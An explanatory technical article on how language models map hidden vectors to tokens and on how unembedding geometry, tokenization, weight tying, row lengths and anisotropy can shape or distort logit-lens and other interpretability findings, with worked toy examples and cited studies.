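# How much interpretability findings reflect vocabulary and unembedding geometry

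## How a language model turns hidden vectors into words

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, does arithmetic on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, often thousands of entries long. Nobody can read these vectors directly. But at the end of each step, the model uses a fixed matrix to convert one vector into scores for words, and researchers can apply the same matrix to vectors from the middle of the network to associate words with them too. Much of what the field reports about concepts and reasoning inside language models depends on this method or similar ones.

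The process is easiest to follow on a single prompt. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a teaching notebook, runs "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" through GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, but its successors use the same basic transformer design.

### Tokens, and why their counts are so uneven

The model's unit of text is the token, which is a word, word piece or symbol from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The prompt becomes ten tokens, each with an identifying number, starting with 14862 for " Alice", 318 for " is" and 616 for " my", and ending with 607 for " her". The leading space is part of the token, so " she", "she", " She" and "She" are four separate entries. Less common words break into pieces. For example, GPT-2 receives "empowers" as " em" followed by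 "powers" (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Transformer Explainer*).

Byte-pair encoding is the usual way to build the vocabulary. As *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (2025) describes it, the procedure merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new unit, then repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. Frequency alone decides the merges, so *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) concludes that the resulting units are very unlikely to match morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words.

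Some tokens appear very often, but most are rare. This is partly because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, falling roughly as a power of rank. With an exponent of 1, the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. A larger vocabulary adds to the skew. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) found that the 2,500 most common words made up about 75% of two large collections of web text. A vocabulary of 24,000 tokens gave nearly all of those words their own token, and enlarging it to 196,000 mainly added rare tokens.

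This affects training, which adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the word that came next. In Kim's models, the 2,500 common words accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss. As the vocabulary grew, the average loss on the rarest 20,000 words rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats, which means the typical probability assigned to the correct word fell from about one in 72,000 to one in 660,000. The vectors for common and rare tokens therefore receive very different amounts of training, which will matter for early-layer readouts.

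### The residual stream

Each token number picks out one row of the input embedding matrix, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. Both occurrences of " my" fetch the same row. GPT-2 then adds a second learned vector that depends only on position, and after that the two differ. (Many later models handle position inside the attention layers instead.)

The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each text position that every layer reads and adds to. GPT-2 has twelve layers, and each adds to this vector twice.

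Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones by taking dot products, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It divides these scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key and converts them into weights that sum to one. It uses the weights to average the values, then adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. In this way, the vector at " her" can pick up information about " aunt" and " mother". The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

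Since each part only adds, the vector after the last layer is a plain sum. Writing $h_0$ for the starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what attention and the MLP add at layer $k$,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(a_k + m_k\right).$$

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this additive view central to interpretability because it lets researchers split the result into contributions from individual components. The contents of the stream change a great deal across the layers. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following one in the highest layers. At the last position of the example, the stream begins as the vector for " her" and should end as one that favours a continuation such as " sister".

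### From the last vector to probabilities

Three operations remain. The final normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. The unembedding matrix, which has one row $u_v$ for every token $v$, then gives each token a score, its logit, by taking the dot product of that row with the normalized vector. Last, the softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, so that they become probabilities:

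$$p(v) = \frac{\exp\left(u_v \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\right)}{\sum_{w}\exp\left(u_w \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\right)}.$$

As a toy example of how these scores are computed, suppose the normalized vector has two entries, (2, 1), and the vocabulary has three tokens. The token " sister" has output vector (1, 0.5), so its logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other two tokens have logits of 2 and 3. Exponentiating the three logits gives 12.18, 7.39 and 20.09, which total 39.66. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities below.

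| Token | Output vector | Logit | Probability | Cosine | Output vector after shift | Cosine after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " sister" | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 30.7% | 1.00 | (1, −1.5) | 0.12 |
| " aunt" | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 18.6% | 0.89 | (1, −2) | 0.00 |
| " the" | (0.5, 2) | 3.0 | 50.6% | 0.65 | (0.5, 0) | 0.89 |

The cosine columns use the standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths,

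$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In the table " sister" points exactly along the hidden vector, yet " the" wins, because its output vector is longer. A high logit can reflect the length of a token's row as much as its direction.

The last two columns show the result of adding (0, −2) to all three output vectors. Every logit falls by 2, but the softmax cancels this common change, so the probabilities stay the same. The cosines change enough that " the" goes from the worst match to the best. So two models with identical predictions can have quite different geometry among their output vectors, and a finding stated in cosines may depend on an offset that doesn't affect the model's output.

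Real vocabularies also have far more tokens than hidden vectors have dimensions. GPT-2 has 50,257 output vectors in 768 dimensions, and at most 768 of them could be mutually perpendicular. Pushing a hidden vector towards one token's output vector therefore usually raises the scores of many other tokens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) study a closely related set of vectors, also one per token. They note that because these vectors outnumber the dimensions, a hidden vector can be written as a combination of them in more than one way.

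### Probes, features and circuits

Researchers also use linear probes to look for structure that need not correspond to any token. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on hidden vectors to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. It multiplies the vector by learned weights, adds a constant, and bases its prediction on the result. High accuracy shows that the information is recoverable from the vector, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues also warn that the probe may have picked up something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech.

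A feature is a geometric structure in the space of hidden vectors, usually a direction, whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour related to it. A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that jointly produces a behaviour. The standard example is a pair of attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that together continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. After "A B … A", they raise the score of "B".

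Probe directions and linear features taken from the residual stream have the same dimension as the stream, as do the vectors that a circuit's components write to it. Researchers can therefore multiply any of these vectors by the unembedding matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens. The logit lens does this to the hidden vector at an intermediate layer, after applying the model's final normalization.

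### Tied and untied embeddings

The model needs an input vector and an output vector for each token. It can use the same matrix for both, which is called weight tying. GPT-2 does this, and the Calvin notebook checks that its two matrices are identical entry by entry. An untied model learns two separate matrices.

Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices saves parameters, which matters most in small models. In Pythia, a family of research models that doesn't tie them, the two matrices hold 73.4% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter version but only 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Smaller models therefore tend to tie the matrices, and larger ones tend not to. Qwen3 ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters but not in those of 8 billion or more, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 don't tie them.

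When a model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, the output role appears to dominate. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied models with similar untied ones. The closest match was a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo models with the same architecture, trained on different versions of a dataset. Because separately trained models have unrelated coordinate systems, the researchers fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other, then averaged the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each token. They also counted how many of a token's ten nearest neighbours the two matrices share, which works even for models of different widths.

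| Models (tied / untied) | Measure | Tied matrix and untied output | Tied matrix and untied input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B / OLMo-1B-0724 | Cosine after linear map | 0.719 | 0.525 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B / Pythia-2.8B | Cosine after linear map | 0.637 | 0.507 |
| OLMo-1B / OLMo-1B-0724 | Shared neighbours | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-8B | Shared neighbours | 71.0% | 36.6% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B / Pythia-2.8B | Shared neighbours | 40.8% | 37.2% |

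The effect has the same direction in every row, though it is barely present in the last. Lopardo and colleagues attribute the weak result to larger differences between those two models.

They attribute this to gradients, the adjustments that training computes for each parameter from the model's errors. A tied matrix receives gradients by two routes, one through the output scores and one back through all the layers to the input. When the team trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, the output route supplied about 70% of the total gradient size over the first 1,000 steps. In the untied OLMo model, the output matrix also changed more than the input matrix. By step 20,000, its cosine similarity with its starting values was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the input matrix.

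To test whether the imbalance causes the resemblance, they trained the tied model again with the input gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both shifts are in the predicted direction, but they are small and come from a single training run per setting. Given the original 70/30 split, a fivefold boost would also raise the input share of the total gradient to roughly two thirds, yet the tied matrix was still far closer to the untied output matrix. The resemblance is well supported, but it is much less certain that gradient size accounts for most of it.

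Tying the input and output embeddings affects the results of reading early hidden vectors through the unembedding matrix. In a tied model, a token's input and output vectors are the same, so a readout at the start of the stream tends to return the current token and its neighbours by construction. The untied OLMo model has no such guarantee, since a token's input and output vectors have an average cosine similarity of only 0.012 before any fitted map is applied. Tying may also make early layers harder to read. Lopardo and colleagues trained a separate readout for each layer to match the model's final predictions. At the input layer, the readout's predictions were off by about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo model, compared with 7.0 in the untied one. They caution that later layers may make up for the difference.

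Some regularities appear with or without tying. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) examined the input embeddings of six recent models, tied and untied, and found that a word's nearest neighbours are mostly the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. In DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest neighbours of "run" are all such variants, not "running" or "ran".

The Calvin notebook shows how easily such neighbourhoods could be mistaken for the result of a model's computation. It multiplies the input embeddings of the prompt by GPT-2's output matrix before any layer has run. For " aunt", the top tokens include " niece", " grandmother" and " uncle". For " Alice", they include " Wonderland". Someone who saw the " Alice" list at layer 10 might conclude that the model was representing Lewis Carroll, but the list reflects only which rows of a matrix lie close together. When the notebook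 adds the position vector, still before any layer has run, " Wonderland" drops out of the top ten and fragments such as "ignty" and "wcsstore" appear. When researchers describe an internal vector by its highest-scoring tokens, it is therefore unclear how much of the description comes from the scoring matrix.

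## Four ways a finding can depend on the output vocabulary

Suppose a researcher reads a hidden vector from layer 10 through the unembedding matrix and finds " December", " snow" and " January" at the top. The obvious conclusion is that the model is representing winter at that point. But such a list can arise in at least four ways:

- The readout returns these tokens for almost any vector, so the list carries no information about this one.
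- The vector stands for something that has no token of its own, such as the name of a ski resort, and the list shows the closest words that do have one.
- Winter words have similar output vectors because they appear in similar texts. The similarity is real, but it was there before the model read the prompt.
- The model is about to write " December", and its layers have been raising that token's score.

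Several of these can be true at once. In the last case, the readout describes what the model is doing, so the finding is not an artifact.

### The readout produces the pattern

GPT-2's final normalization ends by adding a learned offset, $\beta$. If the input is a vector of zeros, only the offset remains, and each token's logit is $u_v \cdot \beta$. The tokens with the highest logits are then the same regardless of the text. *Backward Lens* (2024) encountered this problem when applying the logit lens to gradients. Many of the gradients were close to zero, and the resulting lists of top tokens resembled the list for the zero vector. In GPT-2 medium, rescaling the gradients first produced more lists with tokens related to the target word "Paris" and fewer with unexplained fragments such as "VIDIA".

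Text embeddings are a borderline example. These are vectors that summarize a whole text, often made by pooling a model's final-layer vectors. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, applied the logit lens to text embeddings from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. They found that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly frequent and uninformative, whatever the text was about.

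To trace the cause, they used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. They built an artificial hidden vector whose logits approximate the word frequencies of a large text collection. Then they removed one direction at a time and measured how far the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens moved. Removing the directions with the largest and smallest singular values moved these logits the most. Removing both groups of directions from the text embeddings improved scores on a standard benchmark by up to 14.1%.

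So directions built into the unembedding matrix account for much of the pattern. But some of the frequent tokens may be the model's prediction, because a frequent word is often a reasonable prediction of what comes next, and training shapes final-layer vectors to produce such predictions.

### The concept has no token

GPT-2 splits "empowers" into two tokens, so the word has no row in the unembedding matrix. A readout that ranks tokens can't return it as a single entry, even if the hidden vector represents it clearly. The Jacobian lens has the same limit because it applies the unembedding after applying a layer's average first-order effect on the final hidden vectors at the same and later positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the method, acknowledges that its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and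 discusses extensions for longer phrases. A concept missing from a readout may still be present in the vector.

It is less clear how far tokenization explains a pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) decomposed that model's unembedding matrix without running any text through the model. The top tokens for several of the most coherent directions were mostly Korean characters that shared a script but little meaning. Miyashita suggests that training never integrated the Korean text with semantic structure. Tokenization offers a simpler explanation. A Korean character usually stands for one syllable, which often has no meaning of its own for the character's row in the matrix to reflect. The model could therefore represent a Korean word well even if the top tokens showed only syllables. However, characters from one script also appear together in text,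 which could make their rows similar under any tokenizer.

### The geometry comes from word statistics

Language models often arrange the months in a circle, but this does not by itself show that they have worked out how a calendar functions. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the same circle in simple word embeddings, which have no layers, process no prompt, and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

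The explanation starts from an observation about text: how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, then

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} \approx C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j).$$

In a table of these values for the twelve months, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. Word embedding models approximately learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so the two leading coordinates of month $m$ are proportional to $\cos(2\pi m/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi m/12)$, which trace a circle.

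When Karkada and colleagues deleted all month–month co-occurrences from their Wikipedia statistics, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the correct order (they left "May" out of this analysis). Other seasonal words provide the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August".

The word "May" is a borderline case because it is also a verb. When a prompt makes clear that it means the month, a language model's month vectors become more circular from layer to layer. The basic shape comes from word statistics, but the model improves it using context. Models also use inherited geometry. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models use circular structure for modular addition, such as finding the month five months after November.

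Months are only one example of structure that exists before any prompt. The 2025 paper *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* found a range of semantic information in input embeddings alone. In GPT-OSS-120B, Miyashita found an output direction whose top tokens were software terms such as "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors". A readout that returns all three may therefore reflect one software-related component in the hidden vector rather than three separate inferences about the prompt.

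### The model computes toward a token

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the Jacobian lens showed the predicted next token in the last few layers. This is a clear example of a vocabulary readout tracking the model's progress toward its output.

In earlier layers of the same run, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* interprets them as the model tracking its progress. This is plausible, but the lens averages effects over a thousand other prompts, so the two words show what such a vector tends to make the model write in general. To establish that the model used them to keep count here, one would have to change the vector and see whether the counting changed.

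### What the outputs leave undetermined

Some geometric findings depend on choices that have no effect on a model's predictions. The simplest such choice is a common offset, like the (0, −2) added to the output vectors of " sister", " aunt" and " the" in the earlier toy example. In general, if $z$ is the hidden vector after the final normalization, adding a vector $c$ to every row of the unembedding matrix turns each logit into

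$$(u_v + c)\cdot z = u_v \cdot z + c \cdot z.$$

The extra term $c \cdot z$ is the same for every token, so it changes each token's logit but not the probabilities, the ranks or the differences between logits. Because it varies from prompt to prompt, comparing one token's raw logit across two prompts can be misleading.

This undermines one of Miyashita's measures, which uses the cosine between two rows to measure how interchangeable the tokens are for the model. An offset can change that cosine without changing any prediction. Miyashita also decomposed the matrices without subtracting their mean row. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the largest singular value is 135.43 and the next is 22.88, and part of that gap may come from an offset that has no effect on the softmax output.

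Researchers commonly remove the offset by subtracting the mean row, or equivalently the mean logit. This makes results comparable, but the choice of mean is a convention. A plain average counts every token equally, so rare tokens largely determine it. An average weighted by frequency would give different cosines. In a tied model, shifting the model's matrix would also change the input embeddings, but a researcher can still shift the copy used for scoring.

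A change of basis leaves more of the geometry open. Take two rows, (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. With $z$ = (2, 1), their logits are 3 and 1. Now double the second entry of every hidden vector and halve the second entry of every row. The hidden vector becomes (2, 2), the rows become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the logits are still 3 and 1. But the cosine between the rows has risen from 0 to 0.6. Halving the hidden entries and doubling the row entries would have made it −0.6. In general, any invertible matrix $A$ can transform the hidden vectors if its inverse transpose transforms the rows:

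$$(A^{-\top}u_v)\cdot(Az) = u_v \cdot z.$$

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved a converse. Suppose two models have final hidden vectors of the same dimension, and their scores for each token match on every input. If the hidden vectors span the whole space and both unembedding matrices have full rank, an invertible linear map must relate the two sets of hidden vectors. If only the probabilities match, the unembedding rows may also differ by a common offset.

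| Quantity | Add $c$ to every row | Change the basis and undo it in the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, ranks, logit differences | Same | Same |
| One token's logit | Changes | Same |
| Length of a row | Changes | Changes |
| Cosine between two rows | Changes | Changes |
| Cosine between two differences of rows | Same | Changes |
| Cosine between two hidden vectors | Same | Changes |

(A change of basis that is a pure rotation preserves every quantity in the table.)

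The final normalization restricts this freedom. RMSNorm, a common choice in recent models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to its length. Rotating all the hidden vectors preserves their lengths, so the unembedding can undo the rotation afterwards. Stretching the space unevenly changes some lengths more than others, so the divisors change by different factors and no single change to the unembedding can restore all the logits. In general, only rotations and uniform rescaling remain free before the normalization, and both preserve cosines between hidden vectors. GPT-2's normalization also subtracts the mean entry, so a rotation must keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) on the same line.

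The rows of the unembedding matrix can also change without affecting the output, because a learned scale multiplies each entry of the normalized vector before the unembedding. For example, doubling one entry of the scale and halving the matching column of the matrix leaves the output unchanged but changes the cosines between rows. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by multiplying the scale into the matrix before analysing it.

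Trained models do vary in this way. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models and measured the effective rank of each unembedding matrix, meaning how evenly it uses the available directions. Among 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Two training settings, batch size and weight decay, strongly influenced it. This shows that unembedding geometry can reflect how developers trained a model more than how well it predicts. It doesn't directly demonstrate the theorem, because models with similar average loss can make different predictions.

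### Long rows and top-token lists

Row length can also create patterns in a readout. Suppose the entries of a hidden vector are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The logit $u_v \cdot z$ then has a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the row's length, and

$$P(u_v \cdot z > 3) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{3}{\lVert u_v \rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a row of length 1, a logit of 3 is three standard deviations above average, which happens 0.135% of the time. For a row of length 1.5 it is only two standard deviations above average, which happens 2.28% of the time. The longer row passes the threshold about 17 times as often, although the hidden vectors contain no information at all.

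The advantage grows with the threshold and is about 121 to 1 at a logit of 4. A token needs a high logit to make the top ten in a large vocabulary. If 1% of GPT-2's 50,257 rows had length 1.5, the rest had length 1, and the rows pointed in unrelated directions, that 1% would take nearly four of the ten places on average. The same tokens would also be overrepresented at the bottom of the ranking. Adding the same vector to every row changes the row lengths but not the ranking, so the relevant length is the one measured after subtracting the mean row.

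In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found this effect in GPT-2 small. To describe what each of its 144 attention heads reads and writes, they projected every unembedding row onto the head's weight subspaces and ranked tokens by the length of the projection. The correlation between a row's original length and its projected length averaged 0.73, which means that much of the ranking had little to do with the particular head. Subtracting the mean row reduced the correlation to 0.61, and then scaling all rows to the same length brought it to −0.15.

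Many of the longest rows belong to rare tokens. Some are "glitch tokens" such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which are in the vocabulary but hardly ever appear in text. GPT-2 seldom outputs them, partly because long rows tend to have strongly negative products with the offset $\beta$, which lowers their logits on every input. Multiplying a bare direction by the unembedding matrix leaves out $\beta$ and so removes this penalty. Giving all rows the same length fixes the crowding, but the model uses row lengths to compute logits, so the corrected list no longer ranks tokens by the direction's effect on their logits.

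### Is it a fault to reflect the unembedding?

A finding about a component's direct contribution to the output still reflects the model when it reflects the unembedding matrix, because the matrix is part of the model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) multiplied each layer's output by the unembedding matrix, with the normalization's divisor fixed at its value in the actual run and the mean logit subtracted. The result matched the layer's direct effect on the logits, as measured by intervening on the model.

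However, a direct effect leaves out whatever later layers do with the same vector. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) raises a related problem with theories that derive concept directions from the unembedding, including the theory behind the "causal inner product", a proposed way of measuring angles. These theories describe only the vector immediately before the unembedding, so they can't justify claims about intermediate layers.

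The objection is also too weak, because a matrix can be part of a model and still have properties, such as the common offset, that don't affect the model's behaviour. And most interpretability findings are claims about a particular input, whereas the unembedding matrix is the same for every input.

Whether a direction counts as contamination depends on the question being studied. Wu and colleagues got better text embeddings by discarding the directions with the largest and smallest singular values. But the smallest ones matter disproportionately for next-token prediction, according to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. Removing them may therefore make sense when comparing the meanings of documents, but it would discard part of the explanation for the model's next word.

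## Anisotropy: why hidden vectors point in similar directions

Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity between about −0.07 and 0.07 roughly 95% of the time. Hidden vectors can point in much more similar directions. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between the hidden vectors of words picked at random from different contexts in its baseline, a small eight-layer model. A high cosine similarity between the vectors for two concepts is therefore weak evidence that the model represents them as related.

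Anisotropy is this unequal spread of vectors across directions. An isotropic set favours no direction.

### Average cosine and spread of variance

The most common measure is the average cosine over all pairs of $N$ vectors:

$$A = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(h_i,h_j).$$

For large $N$, the average cosine $A$ can be computed almost exactly by rescaling every vector to length 1, averaging them, and squaring the length of the result. It therefore measures only how far the vectors lean to one side of the origin.

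The other approach subtracts the mean and measures how evenly the remaining variance is spread across directions. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, which give the variance along $d$ perpendicular directions. A simple score is the largest eigenvalue's share of the total variance, $\lambda_1/\sum_k\lambda_k$. It equals $1/d$ if the variance is spread evenly and 1 if the vectors vary along a single line.

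Average cosine and the distribution of variance across directions can give opposite results about anisotropy. If half the vectors are at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), the average cosine is about zero, but all the variance lies along one axis. A round cloud of points far from the origin has equal variance in every direction, but its average cosine is close to 1.

Some scores mix the two properties. The effective rank that Kulkarni and colleagues computed for their 108 small models starts from the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the unembedding matrix, without subtracting the mean row:

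$$R = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\right),\qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

A large shared mean produces one large singular value, which lowers the effective rank $R$. In the models studied, matrices with low effective rank tended to have high average cosines, but some matrices with high effective rank did too.

Another popular score computes $Z(c)=\sum_i \exp(c\cdot u_i)$ for a set of unit directions $c$ and divides the smallest value by the largest. Evenly spread vectors score near 1. But the score also depends on scale, because shrinking all the vectors brings every exponential closer to 1. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) reports results for 125-million-parameter models trained with different step sizes for the token embeddings. At the normal step size, the length of the mean embedding was 3% of the average embedding length, and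 the score was 0.83. At the largest step size, that percentage was still only 6%, but the embeddings had grown several times longer and the score fell to 0.01. The loss hardly changed (2.97 against 2.98). By this score the second model is severely anisotropic, although its embeddings have almost no shared mean.

### What a shared mean does to cosines

Suppose every hidden vector is the sum of a common vector $\mu$ of length $m$ and its own independent noise $\varepsilon_i$ of length about $s$. In a high-dimensional space, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to $\mu$ and to each other. The dot product of two hidden vectors is then about $m^2$, and each has squared length of about $m^2+s^2$, so

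$$\cos(h_i,h_j)\approx\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}.$$

With $m=3$ and $s=1$, the cosine is 0.9, even though the vectors share only $\mu$. Subtracting $\mu$ leaves only the noise, and the cosine drops to about zero.

Any information specific to the input would be in the "noise". If the noise parts of two vectors have cosine $c$, the full vectors have cosine $(9+c)/10$. A fairly strong relation of $c=0.5$ gives 0.95. As $c$ goes from −1 (exact opposites) to 1, the cosine of the full vectors only goes from 0.8 to 1.

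If every vector has the same $m$ and $s$, this squeezing preserves the order of all pairs. Unequal lengths do more harm because they can change the order. If one group of vectors has noise of length 1 and another has noise of length 3, unrelated pairs have a cosine of 0.9 within the first group and 9/18 = 0.5 within the second. If noise length varies with word frequency, a list of the "most similar" pairs will be partly sorted by frequency.

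We can learn little from the length of the mean unless we also know the length of the vectors. Shravan measured the mean and the average cosine of the input embeddings in six recent models. GPT-OSS-120B had a mean of length 21.99, and Shravan called it about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, leaving aside the small SmolLM2-135M. But its average cosine was only 0.05, while SmolLM2 had an average cosine of 0.45 and a mean of length 2.18. If the rows within each model were about equally long, the formula above would imply lengths of roughly 100 in GPT-OSS and 3 in SmolLM2. Doubling every number in an embedding matrix doubles the length of its mean without changing any cosines, so the 60-fold figure mostly reflects scale.

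### From word vectors to dominant dimensions

Researchers found anisotropy in simple word embeddings before they found it in transformers. Mu and Viswanath (2018) observed that word vectors share a large mean and a few dominant components. According to Shravan, these components encode frequency more than meaning. Mu and Viswanath's method, "all-but-the-top", subtracts the mean and removes those components, which improved results on tasks that use the vectors. In 2019, Gao and colleagues described "representation degeneration" in text generators, where the embeddings of rare tokens cluster together regardless of meaning. The same year, Ethayarajh found that contextual vectors from ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 are also anisotropic, though less so in earlier layers.

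Biś and colleagues (2021) described these vectors as having drifted together in a common direction, a simpler picture than the narrow cone many researchers had imagined. They reported that subtracting the vectors' average leaves them almost perfectly isotropic. The drift can be large. In the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained in the standard way, the length of the mean embedding was 63–82% of the average embedding length for those with 125 to 760 million parameters, and 40–45% for those with 1.3 and 2.6 billion. If all embeddings were equally long, squaring these ratios would give average cosines of about 0.4 to 0.67 for the smaller models and 0.16 to 0.2 for the larger ones.

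Sometimes only a few coordinates cause the anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) argued that "rogue dimensions" dominate calculations of anisotropy. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) cites a finding that almost all of BERT's vectors have large values in the same two coordinates. Suppose each vector has 768 entries, of which 767 are random with mean 0 and variance 1 and the last is always 40. The average cosine between two vectors is then about 1,600/(1,600 + 767) = 0.68, all of it due to the last entry.

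Centering fixes this example because the large entry is constant. If the entry varied widely across vectors, it would still dominate every cosine after centering. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would prevent that, but it would also treat every coordinate as equally important.

### Word frequency and the optimizer

The oldest explanation for the drift starts from the training gradient. If $z$ is the final hidden vector after normalization and $t$ is the correct next token, the gradient of the loss with respect to token $i$'s output vector is

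$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i} = (p_i-\delta_{it})\,z,$$

where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves against the gradient, so the correct token's row moves towards $z$ and every other row moves away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all of its updates push it away from the model's hidden vectors. If those vectors have a direction in common, the rare tokens drift together in the opposite direction.

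Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk showed that this explanation is incomplete. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the rows' gradients sum to zero. If " sister" is the correct token in the earlier toy example, the rows for " sister", " aunt" and " the" move by 0.693$z$, −0.186$z$ and −0.506$z$ times the learning rate, which sum to zero apart from rounding. Plain gradient descent therefore changes individual rows but not their mean.

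Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. If one token is a hundredth as common as another, Adam therefore scales up its steps about ten times more. Because of this uneven scaling, the steps for different tokens no longer cancel, and the mean row moves.

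They tested this with Coupled Adam, which replaces each token's running average with the mean across the vocabulary. They trained all parameters outside the embeddings with standard Adam.

| Model and training data | Optimizer for embeddings | Length of mean ÷ average length | Correlation of length with frequency | Correlation with human similarity ratings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20B tokens | Adam | 0.82 | −0.66 | 0.05 | 3.03 |
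| 125M, 20B tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 2.97 |
| 2.6B, 210B tokens | Adam | 0.41 | −0.52 | 0.54 | 2.131 |
| 2.6B, 210B tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 2.129 |

Changing one detail of the optimizer removed most of the embeddings' shared mean, which is strong evidence that the optimizer causes most of the drift. The evidence that the drift harms predictions is weaker. The small model improved, but the 2.6-billion-parameter model barely did, and it did slightly worse with a quarter of the data (2.273 against 2.257). Each large-model result comes from one run. The softmax also cancels a common offset, so a drift of the mean row has no direct effect on an untied model's predictions.

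The rise in correlation with human similarity ratings, from 0.05 to 0.57, is harder to explain. A uniform shared mean compresses all cosines by the same linear rule, which cannot change the correlation. The rise must have another cause, such as unequal vector lengths or better-trained rare tokens.

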